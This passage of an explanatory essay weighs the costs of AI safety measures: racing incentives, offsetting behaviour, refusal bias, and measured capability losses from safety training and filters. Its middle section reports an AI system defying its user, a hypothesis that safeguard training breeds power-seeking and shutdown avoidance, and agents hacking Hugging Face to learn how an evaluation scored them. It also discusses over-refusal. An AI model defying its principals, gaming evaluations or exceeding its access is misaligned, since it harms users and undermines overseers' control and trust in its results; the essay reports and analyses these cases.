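Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a lab that acts alone, because in their model rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

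### How much evidence there is

Models like these are easier to find than evidence from AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage to firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Countries may face the same trade-off if they think others are not taking comparable precautions.

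Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited. There is too little monitoring and incident reporting for outsiders to judge how consistently companies apply the measures or how much they reduce risk. Nobody can use this evidence to show that competition has weakened the measures, or that they would survive strong commercial pressure. A better guide is how developers have acted when safety delayed their work or reduced sales.

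Expert opinion is also inconclusive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant expected AI companies to behave as car and chemical companies had, but under stronger pressure because the winner may take everything. Another suggested that a little coordination would be enough to ease the competition. Developers could, for example, jointly own an insurer that set minimum standards and policed its members.

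### When being first matters less

The argument is weaker if moving early brings little advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage and are analyzing pessimistic scenarios, not predicting them. An early developer can buy up scarce chips, hire the best researchers and sign up customers who find it inconvenient to leave. But a later one can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that the advantages of being late are often larger.

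Easy switching between AI suppliers lets a careless rival take customers quickly, which was Leike's worry, but it also lets a careful developer win them back. In the safety-test example, suppose a developer that skips the test has the whole market for three months and half of it afterwards. If the models earn steady profits for three years, that developer gets about 54% of the total. This is just below the 55% at which skipping starts to pay when the risk is 10%, so both developers test. If newer models replace these after one year, its share is 62.5% and both skip. Even a temporary lead can therefore be worth the risk to a developer when products are quickly replaced.

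AI development may also have no finish line. In a perpetual race, a developer that loses three months this year can catch up next year, and rivals have time to build trust or retaliate. Askell and colleagues still expect pressure to hurry, particularly when the leaders are close. A leader who is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. RAND has modelled when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one in a competition over AGI between two economies. It warns that governments that misjudge this could overreact to leads that would have faded anyway.

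A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attributes the safety race in a very simple two-player model to unrealistic assumptions. In that model, the player who spends slightly more on capability is certain to win, so a tiny cut in safety can be worth a great deal. The trade is less attractive when a small cut improves the odds only slightly. Suppose a developer could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 54% by lowering the chance that its AI is safe from 90% to 81%. Its chance of winning with a safe AI would fall from 45% to about 44%, so it should refuse the trade, even if it regards a rival's victory as a total loss.

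Competition can make firms release AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause early release, especially when firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to free-ride on its rivals' experiments. Such a firm learns of dangers after its rivals' customers have encountered them, so its caution does little for the people exposed to the first release.

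## The case that required safety can cost more than it saves

If firms skip safety tests because they expect their rivals to skip them, the natural remedy is a rule that binds them all. Critics of safety regulation reply that a rule can fail even when the measure it requires works as designed, because people may offset the protection by taking more risk, and cautious officials may keep useful products off the market.

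### Drivers who take more risk

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that regulation had not reduced deaths.

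His first reason was that buyers were already demanding safer cars, so some of the improvement would have come without a rule. His second was that drivers responded to the devices by taking more risks. A driver deciding how fast to go weighs the time saved against the chance of a crash and how bad it would be. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so people drive faster. This response is called offsetting behaviour.

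Suppose the drivers in a region have 10,000 crashes a year. One crash in 100 kills a driver, and one in 500 kills a pedestrian. A new device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20% and does nothing for pedestrians. The result depends on how many more crashes drivers have once they feel safer:

| | Crashes | Driver deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
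| **Device, same driving** | 10,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Device, 10% more crashes** | 11,000 | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| **Device, 20% more crashes** | 12,000 | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| **Device, 25% more crashes** | 12,500 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

A 10% rise in crashes offsets half of the lives saved, and a 20% rise offsets all of them. In the second case, drivers are still slightly safer than before, but more pedestrians die. Peltzman reported roughly this pattern, with "virtually complete" offsets, fewer deaths among car occupants, more among pedestrians and more nonfatal accidents.

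The drivers in this story are acting sensibly, since they get home sooner, but pedestrians get no quicker journey in return for the added risk. In a longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman concluded that regulation had probably lowered the cost of an accident further than the market would have, and so encouraged risk-taking. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) adds that if drivers compensate exactly, the rule produces only wasted monitoring and paperwork.

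Pedestrian deaths are a good test of Peltzman's theory, because padded dashboards cannot protect anyone outside the car. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, although the theory predicts more.

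Other researchers disagreed about the size of the offset, but none of the following three studies supports a complete offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was large enough that compulsory restraints had only a modest net effect, though their estimate was imprecise.

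### Crashes that never enter the data

National totals cannot show which drivers had the safety devices. If careful people buy them first, their caution will make the devices look more effective than they are. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, therefore followed individuals. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996, when many cars still lacked air bags and antilock brakes. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an air bag.

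They then estimated jointly which drivers chose each device and which had accidents. To separate the two, they used factors that should affect the purchase but not the driving, such as whether an insurer offered a discount for air bags. They concluded that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to choose both devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, so they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. They also cited a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

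The result is weaker than it sounds, because only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that air bags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a cut of about 70% to an increase of about 30%. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that this range includes a complete offset, but it also includes no offset at all. They compare their 20% with an engineering prediction of up to 40%, but elsewhere the paper gives 40% as the prediction for deaths and 20% as the prediction for injuries.

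Nor did they observe how anyone drove. They inferred the faster trips from the missing safety benefit.

*Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (Levitt and Porter, 1999) addresses a different gap in the evidence, which is that the main US database of serious crashes includes a crash only if somebody died. Suppose 100 drivers with belts and 100 without each hit a tree hard enough to kill anyone without a belt, and belts save 60 of those wearing them. The database will then contain 100 drivers without belts and 40 with belts, all of them dead, so belts will appear useless.

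Levitt and Porter solved this by using only two-car crashes in which someone in the other car died. Such a crash is in the database whether or not anyone in the first car dies. This correction roughly doubled the measured benefit of belts in cars, and across vehicle types belts cut the risk of death by 50% to 76%. Air bags cut it by 16% to 17% in direct frontal crashes and by about 9% overall. They estimated that in 1997 belts saved about 15,000 lives and air bags 623.

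These estimates apply only once a crash has happened, so they do not refute Peltzman. In the invented example above, the same method would find a 20% benefit however many extra crashes the drivers had. Levitt and Porter acknowledge this limitation. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, go further, arguing that researchers cannot determine what a device does on real roads from crash records alone, because those records omit drivers who avoided a crash.

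Still, if seat belts prevent 60% of deaths, belted drivers would have to crash two and a half times as often to cancel the benefit, which is hard to believe. If air bags prevent 9%, a 10% rise in crashes would be enough. A complete offset is therefore much more plausible for a device that prevents few deaths.

A device with a small safety benefit can also fail a cost-benefit test even if riskier driving cancels only part of that benefit. Levitt and Porter put the cost per life saved at about $30,000 for seat belts and $1.6 million for air bags. If faster driving cancelled half of the lives saved by air bags, their cost per life saved would double to about $3.2 million.

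Levitt and Porter calculated that air bags would have increased deaths overall if one belt wearer in six had stopped buckling up because the car had an air bag. They found no sign that belt wearers had done this.

The Washington drivers mostly chose their air bags, which became compulsory only with the 1998 model year. So if they did offset the protection by driving less carefully, a requirement was not the cause. A rule also gives the device to buyers who would not have paid for it, and a study of willing buyers is weak evidence of how unwilling ones will drive.

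### An official's two possible mistakes

A regulator who approves products before sale can let through a harmful one or hold back a good one. Both mistakes can kill people, but the public notices the first more easily. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and their families can testify at a hearing. When a patient dies who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier, nobody may ever connect the death with the delay. Officials can therefore expect most of the blame to come from harmful products they approve, which gives them a reason to be too strict.

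Suppose a new heart drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it would kill 1,000 people before doctors stopped prescribing it. Another year of trials would show which is true. On average, waiting that year would cause 800 deaths and prevent 200, so officials should approve the drug now. But if they expect only a tenth as much blame for a death from delay as for a death from the drug, they will count the 800 deaths as 80, which is fewer than 200, and wait.

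More generally, let *q* be the chance that the product is harmful, *H* the harm it would then do, and *B* the benefit that waiting would forgo if the product is good. Let *w* be the weight an official gives to lost benefits compared with visible harm. The official waits when

qH > w(1 − q)B

If *H* and *B* are equal, an impartial official (*w* = 1) waits when the risk is above 50%, while an official with *w* = 0.1 waits when it is above about 9%. The racing developers in the previous section make the opposite mistake, because they count the profits of an early release but not the harm to outsiders.

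This argument does not show that a strict rule is wrong. If the damage from a harmful product would be 100 times the benefit from a good one, even an impartial official should wait whenever the chance that the product is harmful is above about 1%. Someone who thinks an AI release could cause an irreversible catastrophe can accept the argument and still want a long review.

Regulators can also be blamed for approving drugs too slowly. Patients campaign for faster approval, companies lobby for it, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to be lenient. It is impossible to tell from theory alone which pressure is stronger, but records of drug approvals help.

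Staff at an AI company who decide what a model should refuse face similar incentives. They risk a news story if a chatbot explains how to make a bomb, but not if it refuses to answer a chemistry student's question. But the student notices the refusal and can switch to a rival, whereas the heart patient never learns about the missing drug. The bias towards strictness should therefore be weaker in a company that loses customers when it refuses them.

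### AI safeguards that may backfire

AI users can offset a safety improvement much as drivers can. Suppose a chatbot invents 10% of the court cases it cites, and a lawyer checks nine citations in ten. About 1% of the citations that reach the court are false. If the developer cuts the error rate to 4%, but the lawyer trusts the chatbot more and checks only half, the share doubles to about 2%.

A safeguard can also stop people who are trying to prevent harm. In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same help. Both a company that wants to repair its software and a thief who wants to break in must first find the flaw. If a model refuses to help either of them but the thief knows how to get around the refusal, it holds back the company more. Security professionals have complained about this.

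Simeon Campos (2026), writing as simeon_c in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, now suspects that safeguards against misuse can make a model misaligned. He had pushed for such safeguards, and thinks the AI safety community favoured them partly because politicians find them easy to understand.

The incident in the title involved an AI system that defied Campos's cofounder. Campos compares its response to "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that", a play on a line from the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He believes safeguards caused the defiance. Developers train models to resist long and skilful attempts to extract help with weapons or hacking. He argues that no human is that hard to manipulate, and that training for such resistance produces something like paranoia, which spreads to harmless tasks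 on related subjects.

Campos claims that training against misuse makes a model more likely to work against its own user, or to seek power, when a task resembles a forbidden one. He describes this as trauma, but the claim does not depend on models having feelings. He also suspects, less confidently, that separate content filters could have the same effect. If a filter shuts down an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) whenever it detects forbidden material, the agent may learn to avoid being shut down.

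He tentatively proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards while helping companies strengthen their defences. For biological weapons he would keep the filters and remove only the safeguards trained into the model. He accepts that unskilled attackers would gain, but says sophisticated ones already get past the safeguards, and law-abiding companies could then use the models for defence.

This is one author's hypothesis about one incident, and he had no similar model without the safeguards for comparison. He also points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity and cybersecurity tests, but break-ins would cluster there anyway because such tests give agents hacking tasks. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation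 was grading them. Pursuit of a higher score explains that behaviour at least as well as paranoia does.

Campos proposes experiments that could settle much of this. Researchers could write a series of prompts, ranging from tasks close to hacking to tasks unrelated to it, and measure how often a model acts against its user. He predicts that the rate will rise steeply near hacking. That alone would not show that safeguards are the cause, because tasks near hacking may provoke bad behaviour in any model. He also suggests a more telling experiment, which would compare models with strong and weak safeguards, each tested with filters ranging from none to very strict. If his hypothesis is right, the rise will shrink as the safeguards weaken. If the rise stays the same, the safeguards are not the cause.

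His test of the argument about defenders is less convincing. He asks OpenAI and Anthropic to work out what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. Each could double its own figure to get a rough total for both, and if the total is above 50%, he would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into the models. But the test has the same flaw as a database of fatal crashes, because it leaves out every attack that the safeguards prevented. A high share could mean that the safeguards are useless, or that attacks would be far more common without them. A controlled trial would be more informative. Researchers could give novice attackers and professional defenders models with and without the safeguards, and measure how much each group's performance changes.

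## How much capability do safety measures cost AI systems?

Much of the disagreement so far depends on how much safety measures reduce AI systems' performance, which researchers can measure at least roughly. The larger the reduction, the more serious the warnings about competition and excessive regulation become.

Early studies had mixed results on whether alignment makes models less capable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits the first study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Askell, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues. The 2021 paper found that simple alignment methods did not harm the performance of large models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the later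 training recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The same year, Anthropic found that training on human preferences lowered the scores of its small models and raised many scores of its larger ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a more systematic study by Lin and colleagues again found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which blends the model's parameters from before and after alignment.

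### How safety training can damage reasoning

The losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A developer may first train a model to reason, then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting its parameters to make those refusals more likely. The model uses the same parameters for mathematics, so these adjustments can make it worse at mathematics, and the refusal examples do nothing to correct this. If every example contains only a few words of reasoning before the refusal, the model may also learn to reason only briefly about everything.

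Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much safety training damaged s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had built it from a conventional model, Qwen-32B-instruct. Huang's team trained one copy on DirectRefusal, a set of harmful questions each paired with the same short reasoning and a refusal, and another on SafeChain, which has long reasoning before each answer. They trained each copy on 1,000 examples, going through them five times.

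They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked the models 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate model judge the answers. The figures below are percentages.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional model** | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
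| **Reasoning model** | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| **After DirectRefusal** | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| **After SafeChain** | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had raised the average score by almost 23 points but also more than tripled the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal cut that share to under 1%, but it lowered the average score by about 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the conventional model it came from. SafeChain lowered the score by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions, nearly twice the conventional model's share.

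The averages are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop after SafeChain means three fewer correct answers. Those three answers account for nearly half of the fall in the average.

Results for two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models were less clear. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, but harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. With LIMO-32B, the GPQA score fell by 8 points with no measurable safety benefit, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

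Hardly any of the cost was a development tax. Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight processors.

The choice of baseline matters here as well. The reasoning model needed so much safety training partly because learning to reason had made it less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar effect without any retraining in Qwen3, a family of models that lets users turn reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes they tested, from 47% to 53% in the smallest model and from 18% to 20% in the largest. The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. A developer that wants a reasoning model as safe as its conventional one therefore has to offset the safety lost by adding reasoning.

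### Attempts to repair the damage

Xie and colleagues, including Huang, suspect that the damage to capability comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Developers often get safety examples from a different, stronger model. Learning to imitate that model's style as well as its refusals changes the parameters more than learning the refusals alone would require.

The proposed remedy, DGR, has the model rewrite the examples before it trains on them. The model puts the reasoning and the answer into its own words in separate steps. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text.

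They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, with three sets of safety data. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts, averaged over three safety tests. Afterwards the results were:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
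|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DirectRefusal** | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| **STAR-1** | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| **R1-ACT** | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal, but only about a fifth of it with STAR-1. The best result was still 9 points below the original model's score. Some of the recovery also came with reduced safety. On one set of 250 prompts designed to get around refusals, unsafe answers rose from 3 to 22 when the model rewrote DirectRefusal.

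Two further experiments support the explanation. Adding more of the original safety data moved the model further from its starting point and made its reasoning worse, while replacing a larger share of the data with rewritten text had the opposite effect. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse. They infer that it could already recognize harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. If so, some of the tax in these studies comes from using far more safety data than necessary.

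The scores probably overstate how much the model forgot. On MMLU-Pro, a test on which most questions have ten options, the model scored 4.3% after ordinary R1-ACT training, which is worse than guessing. A model that had only lost its knowledge should score about as well as chance. More likely, many of its answers were missing or unreadable, perhaps because the test limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens combined. Customers would still be annoyed, but developers can fix this kind of fault more easily than lost knowledge.

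Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to prevent the damage during training. They define the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop:

tax = max(0, score before − score after)

Their method trains the model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the two kinds of problem suggest different small changes to the parameters. Call the direction that helps reasoning *r* and the direction that helps safety *s*. If they point partly against each other, so that their dot product *s·r* is negative, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of *s*:

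s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

In a model with only two parameters, the reasoning step *r* might be (1, 0) and the safety step *s* might be (−0.6, 0.8). The safety step would then undo part of the reasoning step's change to the first parameter. Since *s·r* is −0.6, removing the part of *s* that lies along *r* gives a corrected safety step of (0, 0.8). This is four-fifths as long as the original and no longer undoes any of the reasoning step.

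Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer false refusals without any loss of general reasoning, on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They describe the tax as effectively eliminated, but the mathematics supports a narrower claim. The correction removes the conflict only for small steps and only for skills that the reasoning problems exercise. It does not protect translation, for example, if the training includes no translation. To avoid weakening the safety training, the method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so it could leave out the skills most at risk.

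The definition can also leave out forgone gains in capability. Suppose a model scores 60 before this joint training and 62 after it, but would have scored 65 if the developer had put the same effort into reasoning alone. The tax is zero by the formula above, but a rival that trained only for reasoning would be 3 points ahead.

Latif and colleagues took a third approach with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. They repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy's answers, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies. They also pulled the parameters back towards their starting values. The scoring rewarded useful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. With only 30 training prompts, this method reduced unsafe output and largely preserved the model's accuracy in mathematics. The result is encouraging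 but comes from a single case study.

### From small models to frontier models

Losses would probably be smaller in a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only about 1,000 worked solutions, so it is not surprising that 1,000 refusals could undo much of that learning. Huang and colleagues describe their two-stage procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. They quote DeepSeek's report, which says the company used a late stage of training to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. A company that mixes the two kinds of training may notice and correct a loss that a separate final stage would leave in place.

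The models are also far behind the frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the models s1.1 came from, scores 129 on it, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162. Anthropic's 2022 results suggest that larger models may lose less capability, and the test of SAVeR² on a 671-billion-parameter model is some evidence that a repair can work at a much larger scale.

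But the loss of capability could also be larger at the frontier. Skilled people may spend weeks trying to get around a well-known company's safeguards. Training a model to withstand such attempts could weaken it more than training it to refuse a harmful question asked plainly.

Small losses in capability are hard to detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of AI evaluation, describes a review in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separated the best models well. Another review, of 445 articles about benchmarks, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test with 198 questions, like GPQA, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 1-point loss or gain would be indistinguishable from noise.

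The most useful evidence would be scores for the same frontier model with and without its safety training. Without those scores, the losses on small models are better treated as a warning about crude methods than as an estimate of how much capability leading companies' models lose.

### The cost of filters

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate filters. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that check a user's request and the main model's answer for dangerous material. They are named after the constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate their training data. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

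*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The increase amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the increase in false refusals may be smaller than 0.38 points.

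The 2025 paper presented the system as practical despite these drawbacks. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They first replaced the old pair of filters with one that read each answer together with the question. This made disguised material easier to spot but took about 50% more compute.

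They then reduced the compute this required by having a small model screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger model. The small model used about a third as much compute, so if a full check takes 3 units, a quick one takes 1. Screening every exchange and fully checking a tenth of them then takes an average of 1.3 units per exchange, instead of 3. Together with newer models and other improvements, this cut the compute by a factor of 5.4.

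The second step replaced the small model with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation, and using it cut the system's overhead by a further factor of eight. The final system's overhead is less than a fortieth of that of the expensive version with which Cunningham and colleagues began. Anthropic puts it at about 1%, which is consistent with the other figures (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 is 0.9%).

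When Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, compared with the old figure of about one in 260. The new system also resisted attempts to defeat it better than its predecessors did, so the improvement did not come from weaker protection.

This is the best evidence so far for a small tax, because it comes from a frontier developer's own service. The 2025 filter's overhead was well above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but its successor's is well below that. If computation makes up half of what a provider charges, the old filter would add about 12% to the price and the new one about 0.5%.

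However, Anthropic tested the filters against a narrow set of requests, those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers have any reason to discuss in detail. A filter for hacking might produce more false refusals, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help.

### Removing a skill on purpose

Filters do little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by changing what the model learned. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily as this training grew. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training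 data and to security tasks in the later stage, where the model practises and earns rewards. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

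| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Kimi K3 (predecessor)** | 33.3% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept** | 90.5% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed** | 81.0% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model)** | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. If the test is that small, the model solved two fewer tasks without the data, and chance could explain the difference.

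The most likely reason for such a modest effect is that hacking and programming skills overlap. A model that can find an ordinary bug in the Linux kernel already has much of the skill needed to find one that an attacker could use. To remove the rest of the model's hacking skill, Moonshot might have had to remove some of the programming ability that customers want.

It is harder to tell whether the data removal made the model worse for customers in other ways. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on one of Moonshot's internal programming tests, against 55.95% for Kimi K3, and it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming agents. These scores show that the released model programs well. But Kimi K3 had much less training, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the missing data. Isolating it would require programming scores for a version of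 K3.1 Pro trained with the security data included.

Weaker hacking ability is a drawback for a company that wants to test its own defences, but not for most users. Such a company could use DeepSeek's model instead, but so could an attacker. By Moonshot's figures, the removal left K3.1 Pro slightly behind a freely available rival, so its main effect may have been to avoid adding to the danger rather than to reduce the existing danger. Moonshot gave a similar reason, saying it did not want an open release to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

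### What the costs amount to in time

Extra computation, lost test points and days of delay are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to estimate how long the industry's normal progress would take to make up for each.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, losing one point is equivalent to losing about 26 days of progress (12/14 of a month). An 11-day pause, such as the one OpenAI took in the autumn of 2026, sets progress back by about 0.4 points if all work stops, and by less if staff can get on with other work.

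The other effects need rougher methods, because a percentage point on a test such as GPQA is not the same as a point on the index. For the filters, a natural comparison is growth in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If a company's own capacity grows at that rate, it takes 2.8 months to grow by 23.7% and four days to grow by 1%. The burden on customers may pass even sooner. Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* a month earlier that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history.

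Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3. In that time, the version with the security data gained 57 points on the hacking test. At that rate, the 9.5 points lost by removing the data equal about 16 days of improvement. But the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest, and measuring progress by the odds of success, which accounts for this, gives 27 days.

The estimate for safety training, based on s1.1-32B, is the most speculative. Training with SafeChain erased 31% of what the model had gained from learning to reason, and training with DirectRefusal erased 137%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scores 6.6 points higher on the index than DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model it was built on. If safety training erased the same shares of that gain, it would lower R1's score by 2.1 points with SafeChain and 9 points with DirectRefusal.

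| Measure | Measured cost | Rough equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 2026 filter** | About 1% more computation | 4 days |
| **An 11-day pause** | 11 days | 11 days, or 0.4 index points |
| **Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 9.5 points on a hacking test | 16 to 27 days, for hacking only |
| **SafeChain training on s1.1-32B** | 7.1 points of reasoning accuracy | 1.8 months |
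| **Anthropic's 2025 filter** | 23.7% more computation | 2.8 months |
| **DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B** | 30.9 points of reasoning accuracy | 7.7 months |

These equivalents change with the pace of progress. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI of about 15 points a year would barely alter them. But Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which is 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5 had scored five months earlier. If that pace of about 27 points a year continued, a lost point would equal only 13 days of progress. When progress is faster, it takes less time to make up a fixed loss of capability, but a pause of fixed length forgoes more capability.

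The index is too imprecise to detect most of these losses in capability directly. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a gap equivalent to more than five months of progress. Safety measures could lower the score of every model a developer makes by one point, and no one outside the company could tell from the scores.

Whether a month matters depends on how close the competitors are. Kimi K3 was about six points, or five months, behind the frontier trend when Moonshot released it, so losing one point to safety measures would not have changed its position much. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by less than 0.8 points, so it would have missed first place if safety measures had lowered its score by one point and left competitors' scores unchanged.

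The delay also depends on whether a measure lowers every model's capability by a fixed amount or slows the rate of improvement. A developer that gains 14 points a year and loses one point on every model stays 26 days behind where it would otherwise be. If safety work instead slows its progress to 13 points a year, the gap grows by a point every year, and after five years it equals more than four months of progress at the original pace.

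The conversion is least suitable for refusals. A model that scores lower because of clumsy training can recover with the next release. But if a developer has decided that its models should not discuss a subject, the next release will refuse too, so waiting won't help someone who needs that subject. Even frequent refusals on sensitive subjects may also leave a model's index score unchanged, because most benchmark questions are harmless.

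Even an accurate average can hide how much a filter affects a small group of users. Suppose biologists send 1% of the requests that an AI company receives, and every request its filter blocks comes from a biologist. If the filter blocks 0.05% of all requests, it blocks 5% of the biologists' requests.

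## Will buyers pay for safety and put up with it? The record in cars

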